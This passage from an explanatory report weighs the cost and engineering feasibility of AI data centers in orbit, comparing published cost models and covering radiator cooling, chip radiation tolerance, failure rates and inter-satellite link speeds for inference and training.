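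Estimates of what orbit saves on cooling vary widely. The broker Bernstein, whose figures appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts cooling equipment at about 4 percent of the cost of building a ground data center. Van Berkel puts it at 15 to 20 percent. The cost of the satellite's radiator offsets some of this saving.

### Energy's share of the bill

Epoch AI's model supports Bezos's claim that energy is less than 15 percent of the total cost, and suggests that the share is about half that. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $8,500 per kilowatt. The model assumes that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to the power the computers use, and that the computers run at 71 percent of capacity. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $590 per kilowatt a year, or 7 percent of the total. The price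 would have to rise to nearly 20 cents for electricity to reach 15 percent.

Other sources give energy a much higher share because they count only running costs. Thummala and Falco repeat a claim that electricity is 40 to 60 percent of a data center's annual expenses, and van Berkel puts energy at 65 to 70 percent of operating costs. Neither figure seems to include the chips. Energy can be two thirds of a site's running costs but 7 percent of its total cost.

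Servers account for about 60 percent of the annual cost in Epoch AI's model, or roughly $5,100 per kilowatt, so how long they last matters more than the price of electricity. If the owner replaces them every three years, the data center's annual cost rises to about $13 billion and energy's share falls below 5 percent. If they last seven years, the cost falls to about $7 billion and energy's share is still only about 8 percent.

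Expensive chips also make lost time more costly. Free electricity saves about $3,000 per kilowatt over five years. The owner loses that whole saving if chips that cost $5,100 per kilowatt a year sit idle for seven months longer than they would on the ground, while engineers fit them into a satellite and wait for a rocket.

Turyshev calculates how much failures and aging raise the cost of each year of useful computing. If satellites fail at a rate of 10 percent a year, computing costs 27 percent more over a five-year life. If chips on the ground also improve by 20 percent a year, the increase rises to 93 percent. The second figure somewhat overstates orbit's disadvantage, because chips on the ground go out of date too, although their owner can replace them and keep the building.

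### Whether space solar is cheaper and better

Musk's claim that solar panels produce about five times as much energy in orbit is near the top of the reasonable range. Forethought calculates that a square meter in a dawn-dusk orbit receives three to five times as much sunlight as one at an excellent site on the ground, an average of 1,220 to 1,290 watts compared with 270 to 410 watts.

Some sources, such as Quartz (2026), give a higher figure of five to eight times. A factor of eight would require the panel on the ground to be somewhere that averages about 160 watts of sunlight per square meter, which is a poor place for a solar farm.

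These comparisons cover a single year, and panels don't last as long in orbit as on the ground. Forethought assumes that ordinary silicon panels in orbit lose 8 percent of their output each year, which leaves them at about two thirds of their original output when the satellite's five-year life ends. In those five years, a panel produces about as much energy as the same panel on the ground would in 12 to 20 years. Solar farms usually run longer than that, so most panels would produce more energy in total if they stayed on Earth.

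Constant sunlight is useful mainly because it removes the need for large batteries. Forethought estimates that powering a ground data center only with its own solar panels and batteries would cost about $20,300 per kilowatt of steady power, with batteries making up 69 percent of that. Adding gas turbines as backup would lower the cost to about $5,600 per kilowatt.

Musk also says that solar panels for space are cheaper to make than panels for the ground. Traditional solar cells for spacecraft cost $50 to $100 per watt, far more than panels on the ground. Starlink instead uses ordinary silicon cells, which cost 20 to 50 cents per watt. A panel in orbit also needs no weatherproofing, heavy mounts or equipment to connect it to the grid. Forethought therefore estimates that a finished solar array for orbit costs 47 to 75 cents per watt, compared with 85 cents to $1.10 for solar panels installed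 on the ground, which would support Musk's claim.

Gaalema and colleagues put the price of Starlink's panels much higher, at $10 to $30 per watt, although they call their costs very rough estimates. An orbital data center needs about 1.6 kilowatts of new panels for each kilowatt of steady power, to allow for wear. Those panels would cost about $1,200 at Forethought's higher price and $16,000 at $10 per watt. The $16,000 is well above the $10,000 budget for the whole satellite and its launch. SpaceX hasn't published what it pays. At $10 per watt, the 28 kilowatts of panels on a Starlink V2 mini would cost $280,000, which is high but not absurd for a satellite, so outsiders can't rule out either price.

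Weight is another difficulty. Forethought's array based on Starlink V3 weighs 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of steady power, while SpaceX's figure for AI1 implies 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt for the entire satellite, so SpaceX needs panels much lighter than the ones it flies now. Forethought thinks a stripped-down design could weigh 8.4 kilograms per kilowatt.

Forethought also says that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. That comparison favors orbit too much, because it counts the full price of a longer-lasting ground power plant against an array that lasts five years. With Epoch AI's yearly ownership costs, which account for the plant's longer life, the break-even launch price falls to about $100 per kilogram. Forethought's model of the whole data center does spread ground construction costs over 20 years,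 and it also puts the break-even price at around $100.

### What the cost models find

Published estimates of the cost of orbital computing today range from 1.5 to about 4 times the cost on the ground. They are based on very different launch prices and on different assumptions about how many chips an orbital operator would have to buy.

Forethought's analysis is the most optimistic of those that compare total costs. It assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt both on the ground and in orbit, and compares costs over five years of operation. A data center connected to the grid costs $37.6 billion. An orbital one costs $48.2 billion if launch is $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The $100 case also assumes that engineers can make the equipment 17 percent lighter than on the ground, and the $50 case assumes 54 percent. The orbital figures include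 extra hardware to make up for failed chips.

In the $100 case, everything except the computing hardware costs $9,400 per kilowatt, close to the $10,000 budget implied by Epoch AI's figures. But Futurum's target for satellite hardware alone is $11,000, so Forethought's result depends on SpaceX making satellites much more cheaply than Futurum thinks necessary. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two other objections to Forethought's assessment. Chips on the ground could keep earning money after five years, when the satellite's life ends, and chips may fail more often in orbit than in the ground data Forethought used.

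The consulting firm BCG is much more pessimistic. It estimates that 20 years of computing costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Launch makes up only about a fifth of the orbital total, so orbit would still cost about twice as much if launches were free. Chips make up about half of the orbital total, more than the entire cost of the ground data center. BCG apparently assumes orbital operators buy many more chips, probably because working chips are lost when their satellite fails.

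BCG expects launch to become 67 percent cheaper and satellites half as heavy within five to ten years. A data center in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as one on the ground if the failure rate is 30 percent, and 1.5 times as much if it is 10 percent, both lower than the ratio today. In BCG's best case, with Starship fully reusable and a failure rate of 5 percent, orbit still costs 1.1 times as much. The 1.5 figure may be too high, because BCG also expects launch to fall from $1,500 to perhaps $100 per kilogram, a much bigger drop than 67 percent.

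Bain estimates that orbit costs about 50 percent more today and could become cheaper by the mid-2030s if launch costs fall to $50 to $100 per kilogram. Its ratio is lower than BCG's partly because it uses a current launch cost of $600 per kilogram, which looks like SpaceX's own cost rather than the price a customer pays. Bain also says that launching a 100-megawatt system at $600 per kilogram would cost more than the computers on board. For that to be true with computers at $30,000 per kilowatt, the satellites would have to weigh more than 50 kilograms per kilowatt, but Bain's estimate of 1,000 Falcon 9 flights per gigawatt implies only about 23.

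Turyshev compares only the cost of what surrounds the chips, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt on the ground. To match that with satellites that weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching them must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on operations or links to the ground lowers this limit by $25 per kilogram. At Falcon 9's list price, launch alone would cost about $134,000 per kilowatt. With $30,000 of chips per kilowatt added to both sides, orbit costs roughly two to four times as much as the ground, not counting the cost of building the satellite.

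Van Berkel takes Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, which gives $2 billion per gigawatt. He calls that modest next to the $35 billion to $60 billion he gives for building a ground data center. It is also less than the $3 billion that his figures imply for five years of electricity. But at the 20 kilograms per kilowatt of today's Starlinks, launch would cost $4 billion, more than the electricity saving. He doesn't work out an overall ratio. He thinks inference in orbit could become cost-effective, but doubts that training large models could within ten years, because links between satellites are too slow.

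| Model | Launch price, dollars per kg | Orbital cost compared with ground | Input that matters most | Cost parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 250, 100 or 50 | 1.28, 0.93 or 0.81 times | Launch price | 2029 to 2031, if Starship stays on schedule |
| Bain | 600 today | 1.5 times today | Launch price and satellite mass | Mid-2030s |
| BCG | 1,500 today | 2.5 to 3 times today, 1.1 at best | Launch price, mass and failures | None expected |
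| Turyshev | About 3,360 today | About 2 to 4 times today, without the satellite body | Mass per kilowatt | No date |
| Van Berkel | 200 | Not calculated | Mass for inference, links for training | No date |

The research consultancy Thunder Said Energy estimates that orbit would cost twice as much, in the middle of the range. None of these models is based on the actual price of a rack-class satellite, because nobody has built one. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) concludes that space data centers can't yet compete on cost and leaves a full comparison of total cost of ownership to future work.

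Even Forethought's earliest date for parity, 2029, is slightly later than Musk's, which was early 2029 at the latest. In the models that predict parity, launch must also cost about $100 per kilogram or less, half the $200 that people often cite.

### What it is worth to start sooner

How much extra a company should pay to avoid waiting for power on the ground depends on what the computing would earn in the meantime.

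SpaceX's rental deal with Anthropic gives a rough estimate of what it is worth to avoid waiting for computing. At $1.25 billion a month for part of about one gigawatt, the rent is at least $15,000 per kilowatt a year. In Epoch AI's model, owning and running that computing costs $8,500 per kilowatt a year. Each year of waiting avoided is therefore worth at least $6,500 per kilowatt, or about 15 percent of what a ground data center costs over five years. Avoiding a two-year wait would justify paying about 31 percent more for orbit, and avoiding a five-year wait about 76 percent more. If Anthropic is renting only half of the gigawatt, the rent per kilowatt is twice as high, and each year avoided would justify paying about 50 percent more.

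By this reckoning, a two-year wait would cover the 28 percent extra cost of orbit in Forethought's $250 case. BCG estimates that orbit today costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground, and it would take a wait of three or four years to justify that, even at the higher rent.

Projects completed in 2023 took a median of about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that Forethought cites. But a company stuck in the queue can build its own power supply. In Forethought's model, a data center with solar panels and gas backup costs slightly less than one on the grid, and one that relies on solar panels and batteries costs 13 percent more. A company that can build either kind quickly has no reason to pay more than about 13 percent extra for orbit, however long the queue is. With launch at $250 per kilogram, orbit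 would exceed that limit.

The larger premiums therefore make sense only for a company that can't build off the grid either, because it can't get the land, permits or equipment. Forethought estimates that a solar-powered gigawatt needs 50 to 100 square kilometers of land, which could be hard to get, but the United States has a lot of empty desert, and data centers that train or run AI models don't have to be near a city. The value of starting sooner depends mostly on how widely local governments refuse permits, and much less on how long utilities take.

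Going to orbit also has to be faster than waiting for a grid connection. A company that requests a connection at the end of 2026 and waits five years will have power at the end of 2031. In Forethought's slow scenario, the first 4 gigawatts of orbital computing reach space in 2031, so the company would gain almost nothing by choosing orbit. Orbit would save several years only if SpaceX comes close to its schedule.

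Orbital data centers would also help only a small share of buyers at first. Turyshev calculates from government projections that American data centers will need 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of additional power each year between 2023 and 2028. Supplying even a tenth of that from orbit would take 3,400 to 9,200 new 100-kilowatt satellites a year.

The premium would shrink if utilities and turbine makers caught up, and it would disappear if the rent for AI computing fell to the cost of providing it on the ground. A fall in rent would hurt satellite owners badly because they pay for nearly everything before the satellite starts working. A chip shortage would also remove the premium, because companies with more power than chips would put each chip wherever it is cheapest to run. Forethought expects chip production to limit orbital computing more than rockets do once Starship is flying often.

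SpaceX could still decide to go ahead at a loss. Forethought points out that once Starship is fully reusable, SpaceX will probably be the only company with cheap heavy launches for several years, and that it could use that time to secure orbits, build up suppliers and win customers. BCG adds that a company that does everything itself also keeps the profits from the satellites and the computing.

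## Whether AI chips can be kept cool and working in orbit

Every cost estimate for orbital computing assumes that the chips will run at close to full speed for several years. To do that, a satellite has to shed as much heat as a data-center rack produces, and its chips have to survive radiation with no technician to replace them. Engineers have handled these problems on smaller spacecraft, but nobody has yet done so on a satellite whose computers use 100 kilowatts.

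### Why cold space doesn't cool a chip

An object left in shadow far from the Sun does become very cold, but only slowly, because the vacuum insulates it like the wall of a thermos flask. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate at which it loses heat as infrared light:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the area of the surface in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The emissivity, ε, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator of the same size and temperature would. Good coatings reach about 0.9. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

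One of Nvidia's Rubin chips uses up to 1,800 watts. To radiate that much heat from a single face 10 centimeters square, the chip would have to reach about 1,100°C, so a satellite has to spread the heat over a far larger surface. *AsterMind V1* (2026) cites an estimate that a panel of 4 square meters at 45°C sheds 4 kilowatts if both faces point at deep space, so each kilowatt of computing needs about a square meter of radiator at that temperature.

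A hotter radiator can be much smaller because the heat it emits per unit of area rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Turyshev calculates that raising the temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin (77°C to 112°C) cuts the area by nearly a third. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, so the temperature they can tolerate limits how hot the radiator can run.

### How hot AI1's radiator would get

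SpaceX's June design for AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiator and a computer that uses 150 kilowatts at peak. If 110 square meters is the size of the panel, and heat leaves from both faces, the radiating area is 220 square meters. With an emissivity of 0.9,

T⁴ = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220) ≈ 1.34 × 10¹⁰,

which makes T about 340 kelvin, or 67°C. If 110 square meters is the total for both faces, the surface has to be at about 404 kelvin, or 131°C.

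SpaceX almost certainly means the size of the panel. On its own, heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, and Nvidia's chips have to stay below 105°C, according to Gaalema and colleagues, so a radiator at 131°C couldn't cool them. A chiller could move heat from the chips to a hotter radiator, but SpaceX says its satellites don't need chillers.

In practice the radiator would have to be hotter than 67°C, because it also absorbs heat. The operator can limit the sunlight it absorbs by turning its edge toward the Sun, but it still absorbs infrared light from the Earth. At AI1's altitude this adds about 34 watts per square meter of surface, judging by the temperatures that Gaalema and colleagues calculate. The rest of the satellite also blocks part of the radiator's view of space, which reduces its output by 15 percent in Turyshev's example. With both effects included, AI1's radiator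 would reach about 85°C at peak.

SpaceX has since made the radiator bigger. According to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, the August version has 1,700 square feet of radiator, or about 158 square meters, for a computer that averages up to 175 kilowatts. The table applies the same formula to both versions and, for the August one, uses the 250-kilowatt peak that Musk gave in July.

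| AI1 design | Heat to shed | Radiator panel | Temperature in ideal conditions | With Earth's heat and a partly blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, average | 120 kW | 110 m² | 48°C | 67°C |
| June, peak | 150 kW | 110 m² | 67°C | 85°C |
| August, average | 175 kW | 158 m² | 50°C | 68°C |
| August, peak | 250 kW | 158 m² | 80°C | 98°C |

The chips would be hotter than the radiator, because heat has to pass through the chip's packaging, a metal cold plate, the coolant and the radiator panel, and the temperature drops at every step. In a Rubin rack on the ground, the coolant arrives at 45°C and the chips run at an estimated 85 to 90°C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that if the coolant is warmer than 60°C, the chips will reach their temperature limit and slow themselves down. With coolant at 85°C, they expect the clock speed to fall by 43 percent and the energy used for each piece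 of text to rise by half. They extrapolated these figures from the single operating point that Nvidia publishes, so the real limits could differ by several degrees.

If the coolant reaches the chips at roughly the radiator's temperature, AI1 stays under 60°C only at its average load and in ideal conditions. Allowing for heat from the Earth and the radiator's partly blocked view of space, the August version would need about 175 square meters of radiator to stay at 60°C at average load and 250 at peak. SpaceX could make the radiator bigger, improve the cold plates, or accept slower chips. None of these needs new physics, though each would raise the cost of computing somewhat.

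Power peaks that last a few seconds hardly matter, because metal and coolant take longer to warm up. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends that operators schedule work according to how much heat the radiator will be able to shed and report how much computing a satellite sustains within its temperature limits. By that measure, AI1's average power is more informative than its peak.

### Pumps, leaks and micrometeoroids

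AI1 would use pumped coolant to carry heat from the cold plates to the radiator. TechSpot thinks the coolant is more likely to be ammonia than water. The International Space Station uses ammonia in its outside loops, where water could freeze. About three kilograms of ammonia would have to flow past the chips every second to carry away 150 kilowatts while warming by 10°C. A faster flow keeps the chips cooler, but Turyshev warns that pumping power can rise faster than the flow.

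If a pump failure stopped the cooling, a ton of computer hardware running at 150 kilowatts would warm by nearly 20°C a minute, so software would have to cut the load almost at once. This is why AI1 has spare pumping loops.

Micrometeoroids and debris can also puncture the radiator and let the coolant out. Turyshev gives the chance of no punctures as exp(−φAT), where φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A is the exposed area in square meters and T is the time in years. The August radiator has about 316 square meters of surface, counting both faces. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting five years without a puncture, it would need a puncture rate below one a year per 15,000 square meters.

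Even at that rate, a gigawatt fleet of 7,000 such satellites would have about 150 punctures a year. Designers have to assume that some radiators will leak, so they have to divide each radiator into sections that valves can shut off. The valves, sensors and duplicate pipes add weight.

The space station's main cooling system is a discouraging precedent. It sheds about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted by Tom's Hardware. AI1's June design would shed about eight times as much heat per square meter. The station sheds less partly because its cooling loops run much colder, since they cool a laboratory with people in it.

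Forethought argues that cooling is easier than people assume. It estimates that the space station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, while modern carbon-fiber panels could shed 170 to 360. A radiator for 150 kilowatts would therefore weigh 420 to 880 kilograms if built from the modern panels, but more than 11 tons if built like the station's. However, nobody has deployed such light radiators at this scale, and SpaceX's figures imply that the whole AI1 satellite, including its radiators, would weigh only 1.7 to 2.1 tons.

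Forethought expects cooling equipment to make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, whereas SemiAnalysis says radiators must become much cheaper before orbital computing can be profitable.

Musk answers doubts about heat by saying it's "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", because the company flies more than 10,000 Starlinks. SpaceX does have that experience, but with satellites that produce less heat than AI1. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a Starlink V2 mini has about 28 kilowatts of solar panels, so it has at most a fifth as much heat to get rid of as AI1. A Starlink V3 has perhaps twice as much as a V2 mini.

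### Spreading the chips across the solar panels

Gaalema and colleagues propose a very light satellite with no pumps. Each of its 16,000 panels would carry a kilowatt of computing, so the heat would arise across the whole satellite.

Each panel would be 1.7 meters square and less than a centimeter thick. Solar cells cover the front, and a narrow vacuum gap keeps most of their heat away from the chips. A vapor chamber sits behind the gap. It is a flat sealed box holding a little water at about a twenty-fifth of normal air pressure. The water boils where the chips heat it, and the vapor spreads across the chamber and condenses on the cooler back wall, which radiates the heat into space. A wick draws the water back to the chips.

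The temperature would drop only five to seven degrees between chip and radiator, compared with at least 40 in a liquid-cooled rack. With the back wall at 35°C, the chips would run near 41°C. Gaalema and colleagues expect them to run at a clock speed more than 25 percent higher than chips cooled with liquid at 60°C, while using about a quarter less energy for the same work. A puncture would disable one of 16,000 panels.

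The disadvantage is that the radiator has to be as big as the solar array, while a two-sided radiator at 80°C needs only about 27 percent of that area. The vapor chamber and its supports would make up three quarters of each panel's weight, although they also replace the frame that would otherwise hold the solar cells.

The chambers would also have to survive the fall in outside pressure during launch. The designers would fill them with helium, let it escape on the way up, and then release the water. The startup Sophia Space is developing tiles on the same principle, but SpaceX plans to fly a rack in the near term. The integrated panel could make a better satellite in the 2030s, after someone has paid to develop the custom parts, but it won't help AI1 fly in 2027.

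### How radiation affects chips

A fast particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. If the charge is large enough, it flips a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Engadget that newer chips are more vulnerable because their smaller transistors use less charge to represent a 1.

Memory usually stores extra bits that let it detect errors and often correct them. A bit flip in the circuits that do the calculating is harder to catch. The chip may produce a wrong number and keep running, which engineers call silent data corruption.

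Radiation also does lasting damage. Over the years, charge builds up in the chip's insulating layers until parts of the chip stop working properly. Engineers measure the total dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram of material.

Google has published the most useful evidence on both effects. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of the company's Trillium AI chips and its host computer in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran memory tests, calculation tests and a language model during the exposure. They estimate that a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum in a dawn-dusk orbit would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years.

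| What happened in the beam | Dose | At 150 rads a year |
|---|---|---|
| Memory began to show irregularities | 2,000 rads in total | After 13 years |
| No permanent failure from the accumulated dose | Up to 15,000 rads, the most tested | 100 years |
| Silent data corruption | One per 14 to 20 rads | About 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error that the chip couldn't correct | One per 44 rads | 3 or 4 a year per chip |
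| Chip crashed | One per 5,000 rads | Once in 33 years per chip |
| Host processor crashed | One per 450 rads | Once in 3 years |

Even the most sensitive part withstood nearly three times the five-year radiation dose, which is encouraging about lasting damage. Bit flips are a bigger concern, but mostly for large jobs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip answering one request a second would get about one in three million wrong, which they consider probably acceptable. At the same rate, a training run on 10,000 chips would have a silent error every six minutes. They say the effect on training needs more study.

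Lee worries most that repeatedly correcting errors will slow orbital computers. By a rough estimate from Google's error rates, a satellite with 72 chips would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 36 hours. Suppose a long job saves its progress every hour, each save takes a minute, and the job takes six minutes to restart after an error and loses half an hour of work on average. The satellite would then lose about 3 percent of its time. If software also caught every silent error and redid the work, the satellite would lose nearly 8 percent. Ordinary requests from users would lose less time, because the computer only has to run them again.

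These estimates may be too low for AI1. Google tested its own chip with protons, but satellites are also hit by heavier particles from outside the solar system. AI1 would use Nvidia's Rubin chips, which have 3-nanometer transistors, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the long trend toward less sensitive chips doesn't continue below 5 nanometers. Even so, the error rate would have to be several times higher to change the economics of answering users' requests.

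### What shielding weighs

Google's dose figure depends on 10 millimeters of aluminum shielding. With about 3.5 millimeters, a chip in a similar orbit would receive around 5,000 rads in five years, according to figures Turyshev cites. At that rate, the memory in one of Google's chips would take only two years to reach the dose at which irregularities began.

Aluminum ten millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. A box big enough to hold an ordinary rack has a surface of about nine square meters, so shielding it that thickly would take about 250 kilograms of aluminum. That is within the 20 to 400 kilograms that Turyshev allows for a 100-kilowatt satellite. The shielding would equal more than a tenth of AI1's implied weight, but at $200 per kilogram it would cost only $50,000 to launch. The added weight would affect SpaceX's claim of 70 kilowatts per ton more than its budget.

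Blue Origin might need more shielding than SpaceX, because some of Project Sunrise's satellites would fly as high as 1,800 kilometers, where radiation is stronger. Turyshev estimates that chips behind a few millimeters of aluminum would absorb 12,000 to 20,000 rads over five years at 1,200 kilometers.

Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* that cooling water also serve as radiation shielding. Their satellite would fly at 1,600 kilometers and surround its electronics with a jacket of water and aluminum about 20 millimeters thick. They estimate that the electronics would receive 1,000 rads a year. They also cite NASA studies in which ordinary graphics chips survived up to 6,000 rads, although radiation occasionally forced them to restart.

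### What happens when nobody can replace a chip

Chips also fail on the ground. In Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 Nvidia chips, the chips or their memory caused 220 of the 419 interruptions. If all 220 had been permanent failures, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its chips a year, the rate Forethought assumes for satellites. Many of the chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so 9 percent may be too high for hardware on the ground. Radiation and launch vibration could raise the failure rate in orbit.

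An operator can also lose a whole satellite. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) sets a target loss rate of 1 to 3 percent a year for 100-kilowatt satellites. The table shows how much of a fleet's original computing capacity would be left if the operator replaced nothing.

| Lost each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Average over 5 years |
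|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 97% | 91% | 86% | 93% |
| 9 percent (chips only) | 91% | 75% | 62% | 80% |
| 9 percent of chips and 2 percent of satellites | 89% | 71% | 56% | 76% |
| 20 percent | 80% | 51% | 33% | 60% |

An operator who loses 9 percent of its chips a year has to launch 25 percent more of them to get a full satellite's work on average. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call such spare capacity the simplest solution, but it is expensive because chips are already the largest cost. The solar panels also wear out, and by Forethought's figures they could power only about two thirds of the original chips after five years, so some of the chips that fail would have had no power anyway. An operator that expects chips to fail can therefore launch fewer spare panels.

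Robots could replace failed parts instead. For a one-megawatt group of ten satellites, Turyshev estimates about 70 repairs a year and more than 320 planned upgrades, which would take robots 560 to 700 hours. The work would use about 6.6 tons of new parts and supplies a year. If AI1 is as light as SpaceX says, replacing the entire satellite every five years would require only about 2.9 tons a year for each megawatt. If it weighs the 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt that Turyshev expects, replacement would require 7 to 12 tons. Repair makes sense for heavy satellites, but SpaceX has good reason to skip it if it can build light ones.

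### Whether the chips would be obsolete anyway

Supporters of orbital data centers reply that dead chips don't matter much, because operators on the ground replace theirs every few years too. According to Scientific American, satellites would need new chips every five to six years. In Turyshev's maintenance plan, upgrades outnumber repairs by more than four to one.

The reply is right about the fifth year but weaker about the first two, when chips are most valuable. Suppose the value of a chip's work falls by 20 percent a year as better ones appear. Losing 9 percent of the chips each year then destroys about 17 percent of the value the fleet would have produced in five years, compared with 20 percent if the chips never went out of date. Obsolescence therefore makes failures only slightly less costly, and it adds a cost in orbit, where an upgrade means launching another satellite.

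### What a first flight would settle

The laws of heat don't rule out a satellite like AI1, and Google's tests make it likely that AI chips can answer requests in orbit for five years. Shielding, error correction and spare chips add costs that engineers can estimate. The cooling system, however, is untested. Nobody has unfolded a radiator this light, pumped more than 100 kilowatts of heat through it from a rack of chips, and kept it running after a puncture.

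One AI1 could show within weeks whether its chips stay cool at full load. It would also give an early indication of how often chips fail, since a failure rate of 9 percent a year would mean losing six or seven of its 72 chips in the first year.

An operator would learn very little from a single satellite about how often whole satellites fail. Even if the true rate were 10 percent a year, five times the middle of Turyshev's target range, the satellite would have a 90 percent chance of surviving its first year. The operator would need dozens of satellites in orbit for a year to tell the two rates apart, because out of 50 it would expect to lose one at the target rate and five at the higher one. On Musk's schedule, SpaceX would have to build thousands of satellites before it knew how long they last.

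## What AI work satellites can do, and what has been shown in orbit

One satellite with a rack of AI chips could run a large trained model by itself. Training a new model of that size would require thousands of such satellites to exchange data almost constantly, and today's links between satellites are far too slow for that. Flights so far have been much smaller in scale, and the best-documented ones ran a single AI chip at a time on about a kilowatt of power.

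### Why inference fits on one satellite

A language model generates text in small units called tokens, each about four characters of English. To produce tokens, the chips running the model read its parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter takes a byte. The 72 chips in one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total, so the rack can hold the whole model and still have plenty of room for users' conversations.

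Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model fast enough for people to chat with it. He thinks more efficient chips will probably let one satellite do this work in the near term. Response speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can read their own memory, so a slow connection to the next satellite has little effect.

This helps Musk's case, because SpaceX could run a gigawatt of AI1s as about 7,000 separate computers. But inference alone may not provide enough work for the fleet he wants. Van Berkel cites a McKinsey projection that the world will add well under 100 gigawatts of inference capacity in 2030. Musk's June target was to be launching 100 gigawatts a year by the end of 2029.

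### Why training needs much faster links

Training a large model usually works in steps. In each step, every rack processes a different batch of text with its own copy of the model. The racks then average the corrections they have calculated, so that their copies stay identical. This exchange, called an all-reduce, has to finish before the next step can begin.

Data centers connect their chips with very fast cables. According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip in a GB300 rack can send 7,200 gigabits per second to the other chips in the rack. Van Berkel assumes that each rack also has 72 links to the rest of the building, one per chip, each carrying 800 gigabits per second. Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits per second, and in his orbital designs all the chips on a satellite must share four to six laser links.

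| Connection | Gigabits per second, each way, per chip |
|---|---|
| Inside a GB300 rack | 7,200 |
| Between racks on the ground | 800 |
| Between satellites, with 100-gigabit lasers | 6 to 8 |
| Between satellites, with the 10-terabit lasers Google proposes | 560 to 830 |

Van Berkel's example is a trillion-parameter model trained on a million tokens per step. On 8,000 racks, which use about a gigawatt, the calculations for one step take about 3 milliseconds. Roughly 12 terabytes of data then have to cross from one half of the network to the other. The next table uses his figures to compare a building with satellites arranged in a flat grid or a cube.

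| Network of 8,000 racks or satellites | Capacity between the two halves, terabytes per second | Time to move 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ground data center | 28,800 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Flat grid, 100-gigabit lasers | 2.25 | 5.3 seconds |
| Cube, 100-gigabit lasers | 10 | 1.2 seconds |
| Flat grid, 10-terabit lasers | 225 | 53 milliseconds |
| Cube, 10-terabit lasers | 1,000 | 12 milliseconds |

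With Starlink's lasers, the chips would do 3 milliseconds of work and then wait for more than a second. Van Berkel concludes that training would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, though he calls this a rough indication. He therefore doubts that satellites can train the largest models cost-effectively within ten years, and he calls two or three years "not credible".

His example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a million tokens is a small step for a model that size. Meta used up to 16 million per step for the largest version of Llama 3, which had less than half as many parameters. With 16 million, the calculations take 48 milliseconds, but the amount of data to exchange stays the same. A cube of satellites with 10-terabit lasers could then roughly keep up with the calculations, but with 100-gigabit lasers, the chips would still be idle more than 95 percent of the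 time.

Delay is a smaller problem. Van Berkel estimates that a message takes about 4 microseconds to cross the ground network and 600 to 1,800 microseconds to cross the orbital ones. He allows 20 microseconds for each hop between satellites, but light crosses a 200-meter gap in less than one microsecond, so faster switching equipment could remove much of the delay.

New training methods might also reduce the need for fast links. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before they share results. In tests on small models, this cut the traffic between groups about 500-fold. Some training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Satellites could run the attempts and send the results to a data center on the ground, which would update the model.

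Bezos said in Turin that giant training clusters would be better in space, but training them is the AI work that is hardest to spread across satellites. A single enormous spacecraft could avoid this problem by connecting its chips with cables. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that robots or astronauts would have to assemble it in orbit, that it would need a heavier structure, and that it would be harder to steer away from debris. Blue Origin's Project Sunrise would instead use separate satellites.

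### Google's plan to fly satellites close together

Google proposes to make the links faster by putting the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter as much light. At 5,000 kilometers, a telescope 10 centimeters wide collects less than two millionths of a watt. The fast transceivers used in data centers need hundreds of millionths of a watt, which they can get if the satellites are no more than a few hundred kilometers apart.

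At that range, one beam can carry 24 channels of slightly different colors, each at 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second each way. Satellites less than about 5 kilometers apart could use several beams side by side. At 320 meters, an array of 16 small telescopes could replace the single one without being any wider, which in principle would raise the speed to about 150 terabits per second.

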